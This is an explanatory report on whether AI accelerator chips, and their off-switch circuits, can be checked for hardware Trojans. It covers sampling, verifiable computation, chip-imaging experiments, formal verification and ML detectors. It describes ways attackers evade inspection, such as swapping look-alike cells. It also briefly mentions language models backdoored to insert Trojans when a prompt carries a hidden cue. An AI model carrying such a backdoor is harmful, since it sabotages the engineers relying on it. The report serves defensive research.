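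The formula also assumes that inspections succeed or fail independently. This is reasonable if a microscope operator sometimes overlooks a visible change, but wrong if the microscope may be unable to show that kind of change at all. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the method cannot detect the alteration, the inspector's chance of success can never exceed 50 per cent, even after examining 10,000 chips, because every inspection would fail for the same reason. An inspector who wrongly treated this as d = 0.5 would stop at 598 chips and claim 95 per cent confidence. Researchers have to measure d experimentally, by hiding known changes and seeing how many an inspection finds.

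Some kinds of sabotage, such as a change to the design file or a copied key, make d zero no matter how sharp the images are. Flashbots point out that a hardware Trojan must physically exist in the chip, whereas a compromised key may leave no trace. They therefore prefer chips that generate their own keys, ideally after leaving the factory. The inspector can then examine the circuit that generates the key, but still needs a method that would recognise a sabotaged circuit.

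Sampling may also deter an attacker even when it can't make success impossible. Suppose an attacker gains R if nobody notices and loses C if caught, and inspection catches the attack with probability P. The attacker comes out ahead on average only if (1 − P)R is greater than PC. At P = 95 per cent, R must be more than 19 times C. A commercial foundry that would lose most of its customers if caught therefore has good reason to be honest, but a government may not if it expects a decisive military advantage or can blame a rogue employee. Flashbots outline this kind of calculation but do not consider the threat of detection a sufficient guarantee by itself.

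### Can anyone prove that two chips are the same?

Sampling would be unnecessary if an inspector could check each chip without harming it, or examine one thoroughly and prove that the others were identical. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that neither is possible for the most advanced chips. No known technique can image such a chip's tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying it, and there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. A state could therefore take dozens of chips apart and still have no guarantee about the ones it uses.

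The claim about imaging needs qualification, because Flashbots describes an X-ray method, ptychography, that produces detailed pictures of a chip's interior without cutting it open. However, ptychography is prohibitively expensive and needs a machine the size of a building. A cheaper method shines infrared light through the back of the chip. The light passes through silicon but not metal, so it reveals areas without transistors but little about the wiring above them. It could expose a large added circuit but would probably miss a small change. It also needs the back of the chip to be uncovered, which conflicts with some of the seals that protect a chip from later tampering. Harack and colleagues' conclusion is therefore best read as describing what inspectors could practically do to a leading-edge chip in 2025, rather than a permanent limit.

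A buyer cannot prove that two chips are physically identical, because no factory is precise enough to make two that match exactly. Some security devices even use the tiny variations between chips as a fingerprint. An inspector will therefore always find physical differences and must decide which of them matter. The buyer mainly wants to know whether the chips behave identically, but establishing that by testing would require trying every input in every state, which is impossible for the reasons already given.

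How much this matters depends on how many altered chips an attacker needs. Harack and colleagues consider random inspection useful when cheating requires changes to a wide range of hardware. To hide a large training run from on-chip meters, for example, an attacker would need thousands of meters to undercount, and a few hundred inspections would probably expose them. Random inspection fails when one altered chip is enough. Harack and colleagues give the example of a chip inside a protected group of accelerators that exchange unencrypted data. If that chip lets an outsider in, the outsider may be able to read a lot of secret information, and no feasible number of inspections would rule this out. A device that holds the key for signing everyone's licences would pose the same problem.

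The same safety mechanism can make one altered chip a small risk or a large one. Disabling the off-switch in one accelerator gains its owner very little, but if that accelerator also holds a key that neighbouring chips rely on, one altered copy could do much more harm. A regulator therefore has to work out the worst that a single chip could do before deciding that checking a sample is enough.

Harack and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. Rival states could jointly supervise the design and manufacture of advanced chips, although companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would resist, since this might reveal the trade secrets that keep them ahead. Alternatively, the states could use only older, simpler chips for the parts they have to trust. Inspectors can already reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features. These chips would be slower, so the fast AI accelerator would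 have to remain outside the trusted part.

### Checking the answers instead of the chip

A buyer can use a slow, trusted chip to check the work of a fast, untrusted one. In verifiable computation, a prover returns the result of a calculation with a proof that it is correct, and a verifier checks the proof, ideally with much less work than repeating the calculation. Woodcock and Andersen (2023), in *State of the Art Report*, treat hardware Trojans as one case of the general problem of running a calculation on a machine that somebody else supplied. The proof shows only that the machine did the calculation it was given, so it won't reveal an error in the specification.

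Wahby, Howald and colleagues applied this idea to custom chips in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016). An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the prover, and a trusted foundry with older technology makes the verifier. Wahby and colleagues noted that India's own chip-making technology was 25 years behind the best and about 100 million times worse on chip area multiplied by energy use. A country in that position might gain a lot from using a foreign chip, despite the overhead of the proofs.

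Their system, called Zebra, represents a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications, with all numbers taken modulo a large prime p. The prover receives the input and returns an output. The verifier could check the output by redoing every layer, but that would defeat the purpose. Instead it questions the prover at random:

1. The verifier encodes the claimed output as a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point.
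2. The prover must justify that value using the results of the layer before, in a series of short answers that have to agree with one another. The verifier chooses a new random number after each answer.
3. This replaces the claim about the output with a claim about the preceding layer. The two chips repeat the process, layer by layer, until only a claim about the original input remains.
4. The verifier has the input, so it checks the last claim itself. If anything fails to match, it rejects the output.

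The method works because two different polynomials of degree k can agree at no more than k points. If the prover starts from a wrong output, its polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point the verifier might pick. The prover succeeds only if, in one of the rounds, the verifier happens to pick a point where the two polynomials agree, and the prover cannot prepare for this because it doesn't know the random numbers in advance.

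The chance of such a coincidence is tiny. For a calculation with L layers of W operations each and m outputs, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong result is below (log₂ m + 5L log₂ W)/p, with the first logarithm rounded up. With 20 layers, 16,384 operations per layer, 16,384 outputs and the prime p = 2⁶¹ − 1, this bound is about 6 in 10¹⁶. It holds however much computing power the prover has and whatever the foundry did to the prover.

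This is a far stronger guarantee than testing can offer, because the verifier checks every result as the chip produces it. Even if a Trojan stays dormant during the acceptance test, the verifier still checks any wrong answer it causes later.

### What the proofs cost

Wahby and colleagues estimated Zebra's performance from circuit designs, simulations and published measurements, without manufacturing the chips. They compared it with a baseline in which a trusted chip did the whole calculation. With a trusted chip at the 350-nanometre process node and an untrusted one at 7 nanometres, Zebra outperformed this baseline by a factor of two or three on large cases of a transform used in signal processing, and by about two on several hundred parallel cryptographic operations. It beat the baseline only if the untrusted technology was more than ten years newer and the calculation involved tens of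 thousands of suitable operations. Even then, Zebra required orders of magnitude more resources than running the calculation on the fast chip and trusting the result.

The verifier's workload helps explain why the gain is modest. In Wahby and colleagues' cost model, checking a calculation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations, half of them multiplications, takes the verifier about 100,000 multiplications, compared with about 164,000 to do the calculation directly. The verifier also needs data prepared beforehand by someone trustworthy, and at 10,000 runs per second it would use up a 10-terabyte drive of this data every day. Preparing the data takes more work than the calculation itself, although thousands of verifiers could share the same data. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, noted that the cost comparisons for verifiable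 chips had ignored this preparation.

AI calculations are a poor match for these methods. Zebra works best with exact arithmetic and very few comparisons, while AI accelerators mostly use rounded numbers. Wahby and colleagues warned that translating ordinary computer arithmetic into the required form could enlarge a calculation enough to erase the savings. Ten years later, *Game of Coding* (2026) still described the computational overhead of generating proofs as a fundamental bottleneck, and called most existing methods unsuitable for approximate computing.

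The overhead of proofs may not matter much for an off-switch. The circuit that checks licence signatures is small enough for a trusted factory with old equipment to make, so it needs no proof. It is harder to ensure that the untrusted accelerator runs only when the circuit allows it.

### Correct answers from a chip that won't stop

Verifiable computation guarantees that any result the verifier accepts is almost certainly correct, but not that the chip will keep producing results. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a Trojan could make the protected device shut down the first time anyone uses it. A supplier could therefore still disable a rival's data centre, although the owner would at least notice.

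The proofs also do not stop a chip that returns the right answer from leaking the data it was working on, for instance through variations in its power use. Wahby and colleagues assume that the prover is isolated from everything except the verifier, which may require separate power supplies and electromagnetic shielding, and they acknowledge that closing hidden channels is a separate subject. The proofs themselves depend on this isolation, because a prover that obtained the verifier's random numbers in advance could prepare false answers that would pass verification.

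The most serious gap for AI governance is that a proof covers only a particular calculation, not everything else the chip did. An accelerator could prove that it ran an approved program correctly while spending the rest of its time on a forbidden one. When its licence expires, it is supposed to produce nothing, so the verifier has no answer to check. An accelerator that sends the verifier nothing might have stopped, or it might be sending its results somewhere else.

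Wahby and colleagues suggest that the verifier may need a fail-safe of its own, such as a kill switch, in case the prover gives wrong answers or does not respond. Because the untrusted chip could ignore a request to stop, the switch would have to act from outside the chip, for example by cutting the power. The regulator would then need to know that the accelerator had no other power supply.

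## Experiments that compare finished chips with their designs

A sample of chips reveals more when inspectors recognise altered chips more often. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how often inspectors do so, using four complete chips. They also published their images and software because there were hardly any public case studies of the whole process.

### How the comparison works

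A chip consists of stacked layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above them. The standard cells, which do the chip's logic, are in the bottom layer. The inspectors want to know whether each cell in the finished chip is the one in the layout. Puschner and colleagues worked as follows:

1. **Remove the covering material.** The laboratory mills and etches away the silicon on the chip's underside until the cells are visible from below. This still destroys the chip, but it is simpler than stripping off the wiring layers one at a time from above.
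2. **Photograph the cells.** A scanning electron microscope moves a beam of electrons across the surface and takes several thousand pictures. Software stitches them into one large image.
3. **Align the image with the layout.** The layout file gives the position and type of every cell. The software has to flip the image, because the microscope sees the chip from behind, and correct small distortions from the stitching.
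4. **Compare cell by cell.** The software cuts out the picture of each cell and checks it against the layout.
5. **Review the differences.** A person looks at every cell that the software has flagged.

In the fourth step, the software makes two checks. The first concerns filler cells, which occupy the many empty spaces on a chip and do no logic. Wherever the layout has a filler cell, the software looks for vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright dots. Vias there suggest that somebody has added a working cell. The second check compares the picture of each working cell in the layout with a picture of another cell of the same type. A mismatch suggests that somebody has replaced the cell.

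The photographs show only the bottom layer, so this method would miss a change confined to the wiring above. It also relies on the layout file as a trusted reference. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the design contained nothing malicious and that any tampering happened at the factory or in transit.

### Forty changes in four chips

One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the four chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that he altered the design files because he could not alter the finished chips. If the file shows a filler cell where the chip has a working one, the inspectors see the same mismatch as if the foundry had added a cell.

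Each file contained ten changes at random positions, four imitating added cells and six imitating replaced ones. The inspection team did not know where the changes were or exactly what to look for.

| Chip | Cells in the layout | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
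| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells in the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced most of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum reports about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. The table gives a higher total of 3.4 million cells, probably because it includes filler cells.

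These results are encouraging for older chips, but the samples are small. At the 95 per cent confidence level, finding all 18 replaced cells at the three larger nodes is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 85 per cent, and finding three out of six at 28 nanometres is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. Both ranges assume that the random replacements resemble those an attacker would make, which turned out to be the experiment's main weakness.

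The team initially hoped that better pictures would solve the problem at 28 nanometres. Dust and debris had affected 161 cells across the four chips, and on the smallest chip a single hair could cover a whole row. A clean room or a microscope built for photographing chips would reduce this contamination. Steffen Becker, another member of the team, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars. He considered the inspection too expensive to be worthwhile without a concrete suspicion.

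A regulator could reasonably disagree with Becker about when to inspect, since one altered production run might disable thousands of off-switches. But few buyers could carry out such inspections. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) reports that most organisations rely on quick functional checks instead.

### Cells that look the same

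In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images to find out why the inspection had worked less well at 28 nanometres. The images might have been too noisy, or the cells themselves might have looked too similar. A better microscope would help with noise but not necessarily with similar-looking cells.

To separate the two explanations, they reduced each picture to points marking the vias. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples (fewer for rare types) and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. A speck of dust or a blurred spot in one picture has little effect on the result, which mainly shows the pattern that the library's designers gave the cell.

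They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of vias that match. If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the via patterns are indistinguishable.

Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three larger nodes, but 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library scored 1, compared with one pair each in the 40- and 90-nanometre libraries and none in the 65-nanometre library.

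Noise in the pictures cannot easily explain this, because the averaging removes most of it. Dorschel and colleagues found that the 28-nanometre pictures were worse and had to use a more careful method to locate the vias, but the patterns were still more alike after they had dealt with the noise. Sharper pictures will not distinguish two cells that have their vias in the same places.

The conclusion may not hold for other kinds of photograph. Some of the matching pairs differ slightly in other visible structures, though Dorschel and colleagues doubt that these differences are of much practical use. Photographing the lowest wiring layer from the front might also separate some similar pairs, but it would cost more and help little with the most similar ones.

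On the original test, the new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. It reduced false alarms about replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres and from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres. But false alarms rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where the software misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. The original method worked better on those images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

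However, they also tried a harder test than random replacement. They took the ten most similar pairs of cells at each node and checked whether the method would detect one cell of a pair being exchanged for the other. Exchanges within pairs that had a score of 1 nearly always escaped detection. Even at 65 nanometres, where no pair matched perfectly, the method missed about half of the exchanges for two of the ten pairs.

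The earlier detection rate of 37 out of 40 therefore applies to an attacker who picks cells at random, but a competent attacker would look for cells that the inspectors cannot tell apart. The chance of recognising an altered chip in the sampling formula would then be close to zero, and taking more chips apart would not help. Dorschel and colleagues also showed, in processor designs that they did not manufacture as chips, that such replacements could defeat an important security protection.

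Better image-analysis software would not solve the problem either, because it cannot distinguish two cells if the images contain no difference between them. *EVHA* (2022) proposed a computer-vision system to detect "the smallest possible change to a design" in electron-microscope images, but that system would have the same limit.

### Designing a chip that inspectors can check

The designer can remedy this before laying out the chip by measuring how similar the library's cells are and excluding the ones that look alike. For the 28-nanometre library, this meant excluding nine types of cell. When Dorschel and colleagues rebuilt their processor without them, its area grew by only 0.013 per cent, its timing worsened by 0.047 per cent and its power use rose by 0.022 per cent.

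The foundry still has the excluded cells and could put one into the chip. But the honest design would no longer contain a cell that looks like it, so the replacement would look different from whatever it replaced. This analysis has to be done only once per library, and a designer who has the library's detailed drawings can do it without first photographing a chip.

Dorschel and colleagues also want library makers to ensure that no two cell types share a via pattern. This seems a sensible requirement for safety hardware, but the chip's designer has to apply it before manufacture, so a regulator can't add it to a finished accelerator.

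The evidence comes from four libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues suspect that cells become more alike as designers pack them more tightly, and predict that the problem will get worse at smaller nodes. That is plausible, but the four libraries do not show a steady trend, since the 90-nanometre library has a perfect match and the 65-nanometre one does not. Somebody would have to measure an accelerator's library to find out how alike its cells are.

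### Changes that ordinary images do not show

Removing look-alike cells protects against an attacker who swaps cells, but a foundry can also alter a transistor's doping, the small amounts of other elements added to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Different doping can change what a circuit does without changing its outline or vias.

Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, writes that changes in doping would escape electron microscopes, X-ray imaging and infrared cameras. This is true of ordinary electron microscope images, but Dorschel and colleagues cite special electron microscope techniques that make differences in doping visible. They left doping out of their study because they expect good images of this kind to be expensive and difficult to get across a whole chip.

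An inspector with limited laboratory time might therefore reasonably use the special technique only on the most critical parts, such as the circuit that checks an off-switch's licences. Inspecting only those parts would not rule out a doping change elsewhere that bypassed the circuit.

### Looking inside without destroying the chip

Destructive inspection can cover only a sample of chips, however good the images become. A non-destructive method would let inspectors check the chips a data centre will use.

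X-ray imaging comes closest to providing the necessary detail. In ptychography, a chip moves through a narrow X-ray beam in small overlapping steps, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each position. A computer then works out what structure would have produced those patterns. Repeating this from different angles gives a three-dimensional picture. This requires a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator that produces extremely bright X-rays.

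Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, describe how their team developed the method at a Swiss synchrotron. They began with a 22-nanometre Intel processor and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide so that the X-rays could get through. Later they tilted the chip in the beam, which let them scan a flat chip without cutting out a sample. With this version, they scanned a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

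As an early test, the researchers put one small flaw into the design file for the chip's lowest wiring layer. When they compared the file with the X-ray picture, the flaw was "immediately obvious". The result matters because it concerns a node below 28 nanometres and a kind of change that the Bochum photographs would not show. But they planted this single flaw themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how many changes an inspector would miss.

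The method is also slow. Scanning a square 300 micrometres wide took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nanometres, which is too coarse to show individual cells clearly. At 19 nanometres, scanning an area 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours.

By 2024 the Swiss team had reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* identifies the chip they imaged as an AMD Ryzen processor made at 7 nanometres, which is much closer to a modern accelerator. However, the researchers imaged only a piece less than 5 micrometres across, which they had cut out of the processor.

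Levi, who took part in the work, said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that after a few upgrades there was "no real barrier" to offering even finer chip imaging as a service. But a year later, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, including Levi, wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods still lacked the throughput for large-scale inspection.

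Research since then has not closed the gap. *BeST* (2026) used a synchrotron in Hamburg to X-ray a commercial microcontroller and test a new way of reconstructing the images. But the chip was a 40-nanometre one, the researchers had to thin it from the back first, and they measured only a selected region.

A laboratory without a synchrotron has to accept less detail. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, built an X-ray instrument at NIST around a modified electron microscope. It resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometres in a 130-nanometre chip, whereas commercial X-ray tools typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. Scanning a region of about 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector, and they estimate that two hours would have produced a similar picture. However,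 they had first ground the chip down to a stack of six circuit layers only 3.3 micrometres thick.

An X-ray scan may damage a chip even if it leaves the chip in one piece. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025) classes X-ray tomography as destructive because of the radiation, and Aidukas and colleagues are trying to lower the dose. A buyer would need to know that the scan had not damaged an accelerator before installing it.

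For the cheaper infrared method, Huang removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera and photographed chips through their backs while they were still on their circuit boards. He tested a touchscreen controller from older iPhones and a 55-nanometre processor. At best, each pixel covered a little over 1 micrometre, so he could count the large blocks and see the outlines of memories but could not make out individual logic gates.

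Huang suggests combining the camera with a self-test that is hard to fake. A Trojan would then need extra circuitry to produce the right answers, and the camera might detect the space it takes up. He estimates that this circuitry would cover several square micrometres in a 28-nanometre process. The method requires a suitable self-test in the original design, and nobody has shown that it catches real Trojans.

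*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, May 2026) reported that infrared images of a 22-nanometre chip could not resolve individual memory cells, but could set limits on how many bits a block of memory held. Those limits would help an inspector look for hidden memory, which could store unauthorised software.

Engineers can also scan a chip from behind with an infrared laser. Huang mentions a tool for this that costs roughly a million dollars, which other researchers had used on an FPGA. Magnetic imaging measures the magnetic fields of electric currents inside the package. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* describes how engineers used it to locate a short circuit in an iPhone's A12 processor package by comparing a faulty device with a good one. A short circuit carries a noticeable current, but a dormant Trojan may carry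 hardly any, so a method that finds faults may still miss Trojans.

| Method | Detail it can show | Equipment | Chips that researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron X-rays, flat chip | 18.9 nm | Particle accelerator | Part of a 16 nm chip |
| Synchrotron X-rays, cut sample | 4 nm | Particle accelerator | Tiny piece of a 7 nm processor |
| Laboratory X-rays | 75–80 nm | Modified electron microscope and X-ray detector | Thinned region of a 130 nm chip |
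| Infrared camera | About 1 micrometre | Modified consumer camera | Touchscreen controller, 55 nm processor, 22 nm memory |
| Infrared laser | Limited by the wavelength of the light | Tool costing about $1 million | FPGA |
| Magnetic imaging | Location of a current fault | Diamond-based magnetic sensor | iPhone A12 package |

### The distance to an AI accelerator

Current accelerators use nodes of about 5 nanometres or smaller. There appears to be no published experiment in which someone hid changes in such a chip and an independent team tried to find them. The smallest node in the Bochum test was 28 nanometres. The X-ray images at 16 and 7 nanometres show that researchers can see very small structures, but not how often inspectors would recognise an altered chip.

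The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the circuit. Petrie's 10,000 off-switch blocks would contain about 100 million logic gates. If we treat each gate as one cell and assume the Bochum rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, the software would wrongly flag about 33,000 gates in an unaltered chip. A whole accelerator with 80 billion transistors has about 20 billion gates, at four transistors per gate, and would produce about 6.7 million false alarms. At one minute per flag, a person would need about 550 hours to review the blocks and 110,000 hours, or about 60 working years, to review the accelerator.

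This is only a rough illustration. The error rate at 5 nanometres might be much higher or lower than at the nodes the team tested, and much of an accelerator is memory, which is very regular and may be easier to check. Better software would also help. On the 28-nanometre chip, Dorschel and colleagues' method removed almost three-quarters of the false alarms from replaced cells.

An inspector could reduce the work further by photographing two chips from the same production run and checking only the cells flagged on both. Dust would fall in different places on each chip, while a change to the shared masks would appear in the same place on both. If all the false alarms were random, about one cell in 9 million would be flagged on both chips, leaving about 11 flags in the off-switch blocks and 2,200 in the whole accelerator. The actual reduction would be smaller, because some false alarms come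 from the software confusing similar cells and would recur. The method would also miss a real alteration if only one chip had it.

Photographing the chips would also be slow. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute, advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so 80 billion transistors occupy up to about 800 square millimetres. At the speed of the Bochum 28-nanometre scan, one microscope would take more than three years to photograph that area, and smaller features would require finer, slower images. Several microscopes or a faster one would reduce the time, but an inspector examining 299 accelerators, as in the sampling example, would need an enormous laboratory.

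Synchrotron X-ray imaging is even slower. At the 2022 speed for 19-nanometre images, one square millimetre would take about four years. Levi and Aeppli expected better X-ray sources and optics to eventually increase the supply of X-rays 10,000-fold. If the whole increase were used for speed, a square millimetre would take about four hours and a whole AI accelerator chip about four months.

Photographing only the off-switch blocks would take a regulator less than a week at the Bochum speed, because they cover about 4 square millimetres, though they are scattered across the chip. The regulator would also have to check the surrounding circuits and wiring, because the foundry might have left every block intact and added a route around them.

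Inspection is much more realistic for the older, simpler chips that Harack and colleagues suggest using for the trusted parts. At the Bochum error rate, a licence-checking circuit of 9,000 gates would produce about three false alarms, and an expert could examine each one carefully. If the designer had excluded look-alike cells, a foundry would struggle to swap any of the circuit's cells unnoticed.

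## Experiments on checking designs and testing chips electrically

The Bochum inspection would miss a Trojan that was already in the approved design, because the chip would match that design's layout. Someone therefore has to check the design itself, preferably before manufacture.

This is difficult because an accelerator's design combines bought-in blocks, the work of many employees and the output of design software.

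The software is a problem even if a reviewer reads every line of the design. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that added a back door whenever it translated the login program. It also copied this behaviour into any new version of itself that it translated. The back door would therefore survive after he deleted the suspicious lines from the compiler's source code, and someone who then read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong.

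Chip design software also translates readable code into a description of logic gates that people can hardly read, so a reviewer has to check the gates as well as the code. A second program, ideally from another vendor, can test whether the gates do what the code describes. This helps unless someone has compromised both programs in compatible ways.

Designers have also begun to use language models to write chip code. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defence against models that an attacker has trained to insert a Trojan when a request contains a hidden cue. The defence worked on models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, but the paper leaves cues within the functional requirements to future work.

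### Reading, simulating and proving

In the simplest check, engineers read the design's code and ask what each part is for. They can go further by simulating the design in software and comparing its outputs with the specification. But as with tests of finished chips, the condition that activates a Trojan may never arise during the simulation. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain* (Pintur, 2025) describes an experiment that fed random inputs to bought-in design blocks on an FPGA while measuring its power use. The measurements revealed a Trojan once it was active, but random inputs were an impractical way to activate it.

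Formal verification can cover conditions that no tester thought to try. An engineer writes a property that the design must always have, such as "the essential logic never runs when the usage allowance is zero". Software then either proves that the property holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates it. For a small circuit, the proof can cover every input and every state the circuit can reach.

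Larger circuits have too many states to check them all, so engineers often use bounded model checking, which looks for violations only within a set number of steps. With a limit of 100 clock cycles, the check covers a ten-millionth of a second of operation on a one-gigahertz chip. Some methods can extend a proof to unlimited time, but they become harder to use as the circuit grows.

A proof covers only the stated property. A design could satisfy the example above and still fail as an off-switch if its allowance never reached zero. The engineer would also have to prove that every operation reduces the allowance and that only a valid licence increases it. Nobody can be sure that a list of such properties is complete, and a supplier who knows the list can look for what it omits.

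Assumptions about the inputs can leave another gap. In May 2026, researchers from North Dakota State University and a partner university recommended that designers' proofs also account for illegal input conditions, according to NDSU (2026).

*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) reduces the need for a specification by comparing two runs of the same design. It applies to specialised circuits whose earlier work should not affect later results. Two runs with different histories should give the same answer to the same input, so a difference may indicate a Trojan. The method could suit an encryption circuit, but not a usage meter, whose readings are supposed to depend on earlier activity.

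### What VeriChat found

In July 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ*, reported on VeriChat, an AI assistant from the University of Florida, under a headline saying that it exposed hardware back doors in seconds. The underlying paper, Saha, Hasan and colleagues' *VeriChat* (2026), describes it more modestly as a tool to support engineers. VeriChat answers questions using a library of 28,221 articles and can run simulations and formal verification on a design that the user uploads.

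Saha and colleagues asked VeriChat 40 questions about hardware security. A human expert checked each factual claim in the answers and judged 87.73 per cent of the claims correct. Antipov's report gives this figure as VeriChat's accuracy, which is easy to mistake for a detection rate.

The evidence that VeriChat can detect Trojans is one demonstration on a small block used in AES, a widely used encryption standard. The block contained a Trojan that leaked the secret key after a rare sequence of inputs. VeriChat found seven one-bit storage circuits that a block without the Trojan would not need, simulated the leak and then produced a formal counterexample.

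The demonstration was easier than a real inspection would be. One of the seven storage circuits was named "trojan_armed", a name that a malicious supplier would presumably avoid. Each random input had about a 1 in 17 million chance of completing the sequence that activated the Trojan, so testing a million inputs per second would find it in about 17 seconds on average. If the chance were 1 in 2⁶⁴, the same testing would take more than 500,000 years. VeriChat had also already read the sequence in the code, and the property it finally checked described what should happen after that sequence, so the formal step confirmed an existing suspicion.

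Antipov also points out that the team running the demonstration had planted the Trojan. The result shows that an AI system can operate several verification tools and interpret their output, but not how often VeriChat would find a Trojan that somebody else had hidden.

### Classifiers and unfamiliar circuits

Classifiers are an older use of AI in this field. Researchers train a program on many designs with the Trojan gates labelled, and it learns which features distinguish those gates, such as how many other gates feed into each one. Much of this work uses Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with artificial Trojans.

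*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such programs recognise Trojans or only circuits they have seen before. Trust-Hub often contains several versions of one circuit, each with a different Trojan. If one version is used for training and another for testing, the program has already seen nearly all the non-Trojan gates in the test. Among the circuits with several versions, 46,626 of 46,628 non-Trojan gates had the same name as a gate in another version.

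They used the same classifiers and changed only which gates they held back for testing. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of Trojan gates found with the share of flagged gates that belong to a Trojan. A perfect score is 1.

| What the classifier had not seen in training | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---:|---:|
| The individual test gates | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| The test file, though other versions of the circuit were in training | 0.64 | 0.73 |
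| Any version of the test circuit | 0.46 | 0.46 |

On unfamiliar circuits, the random forest found 39 per cent of the Trojan gates and XGBoost found 55 per cent. With only five groups of circuits, the size of the drop is uncertain, but the scores fell in all five. A regulator would be checking a new accelerator, so the bottom row is the relevant one.

False alarms are the other difficulty. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) trained a classifier that found 69 per cent of Trojan gates and wrongly flagged 4.74 of every 1,000 gates. They split the gates randomly between training and testing, so the classifier would probably do worse on an unfamiliar circuit.

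At that rate, a licence-checking circuit of 9,000 gates would produce about 43 false alarms. An engineer could investigate all of them, and would have to do so only once even if a chip contained 10,000 copies of the circuit. Finding one gate could also lead the engineer to the others, so missing 31 per cent of them matters less than it may seem. A whole accelerator with 20 billion gates would produce about 95 million false alarms at the same rate.

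Some detectors do better on unfamiliar circuits. Whitten and colleagues cite SALTY, a system that found 98.47 per cent of Trojan gates in groups of circuits it had not seen and correctly cleared 98.14 per cent of normal gates. This is good evidence that detectors can improve on the poor scores in the table. But SALTY still wrongly flagged about 19 normal gates per 1,000. Normal gates outnumber Trojan gates by 158 to 1 in Whitten and colleagues' data, and at that ratio about three-quarters of SALTY's alarms would be false.

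A 2025 contest at the ICCAD chip design conference shows another way a benchmark can make a detector look better than it is. Contestants had to find ten types of Trojan and received labelled examples in advance. In *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) wrote simple rules to recognise the types without machine learning. The rules scored an average of 2.957 out of 3 on the altered designs, beating the top five teams, and processed all 60 hidden test cases in under a minute. They are a quick way to catch known Trojans, but an attacker could design a type that isn't among the ten.

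### Language models as detectors

A language model can read the designer's code before other software turns it into gates. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models trained on chip code to turn each design into a list of numbers, which a classifier then labelled as clean or altered. The team used GPT-4.1 to insert Trojans into about 4,000 small designs, making more than 17,000 altered versions. Before the test, they removed names and comments that could give a Trojan away, which the VeriChat demonstration did not do.

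The best versions of TrojanLoC reached an F1 score of 0.99 at detecting altered designs. GPT-4o scored 0.96 when simply asked whether a design contained a Trojan. TrojanLoC also identified the altered lines with an F1 score of up to 0.89, which would help a reviewer decide where to start reading.

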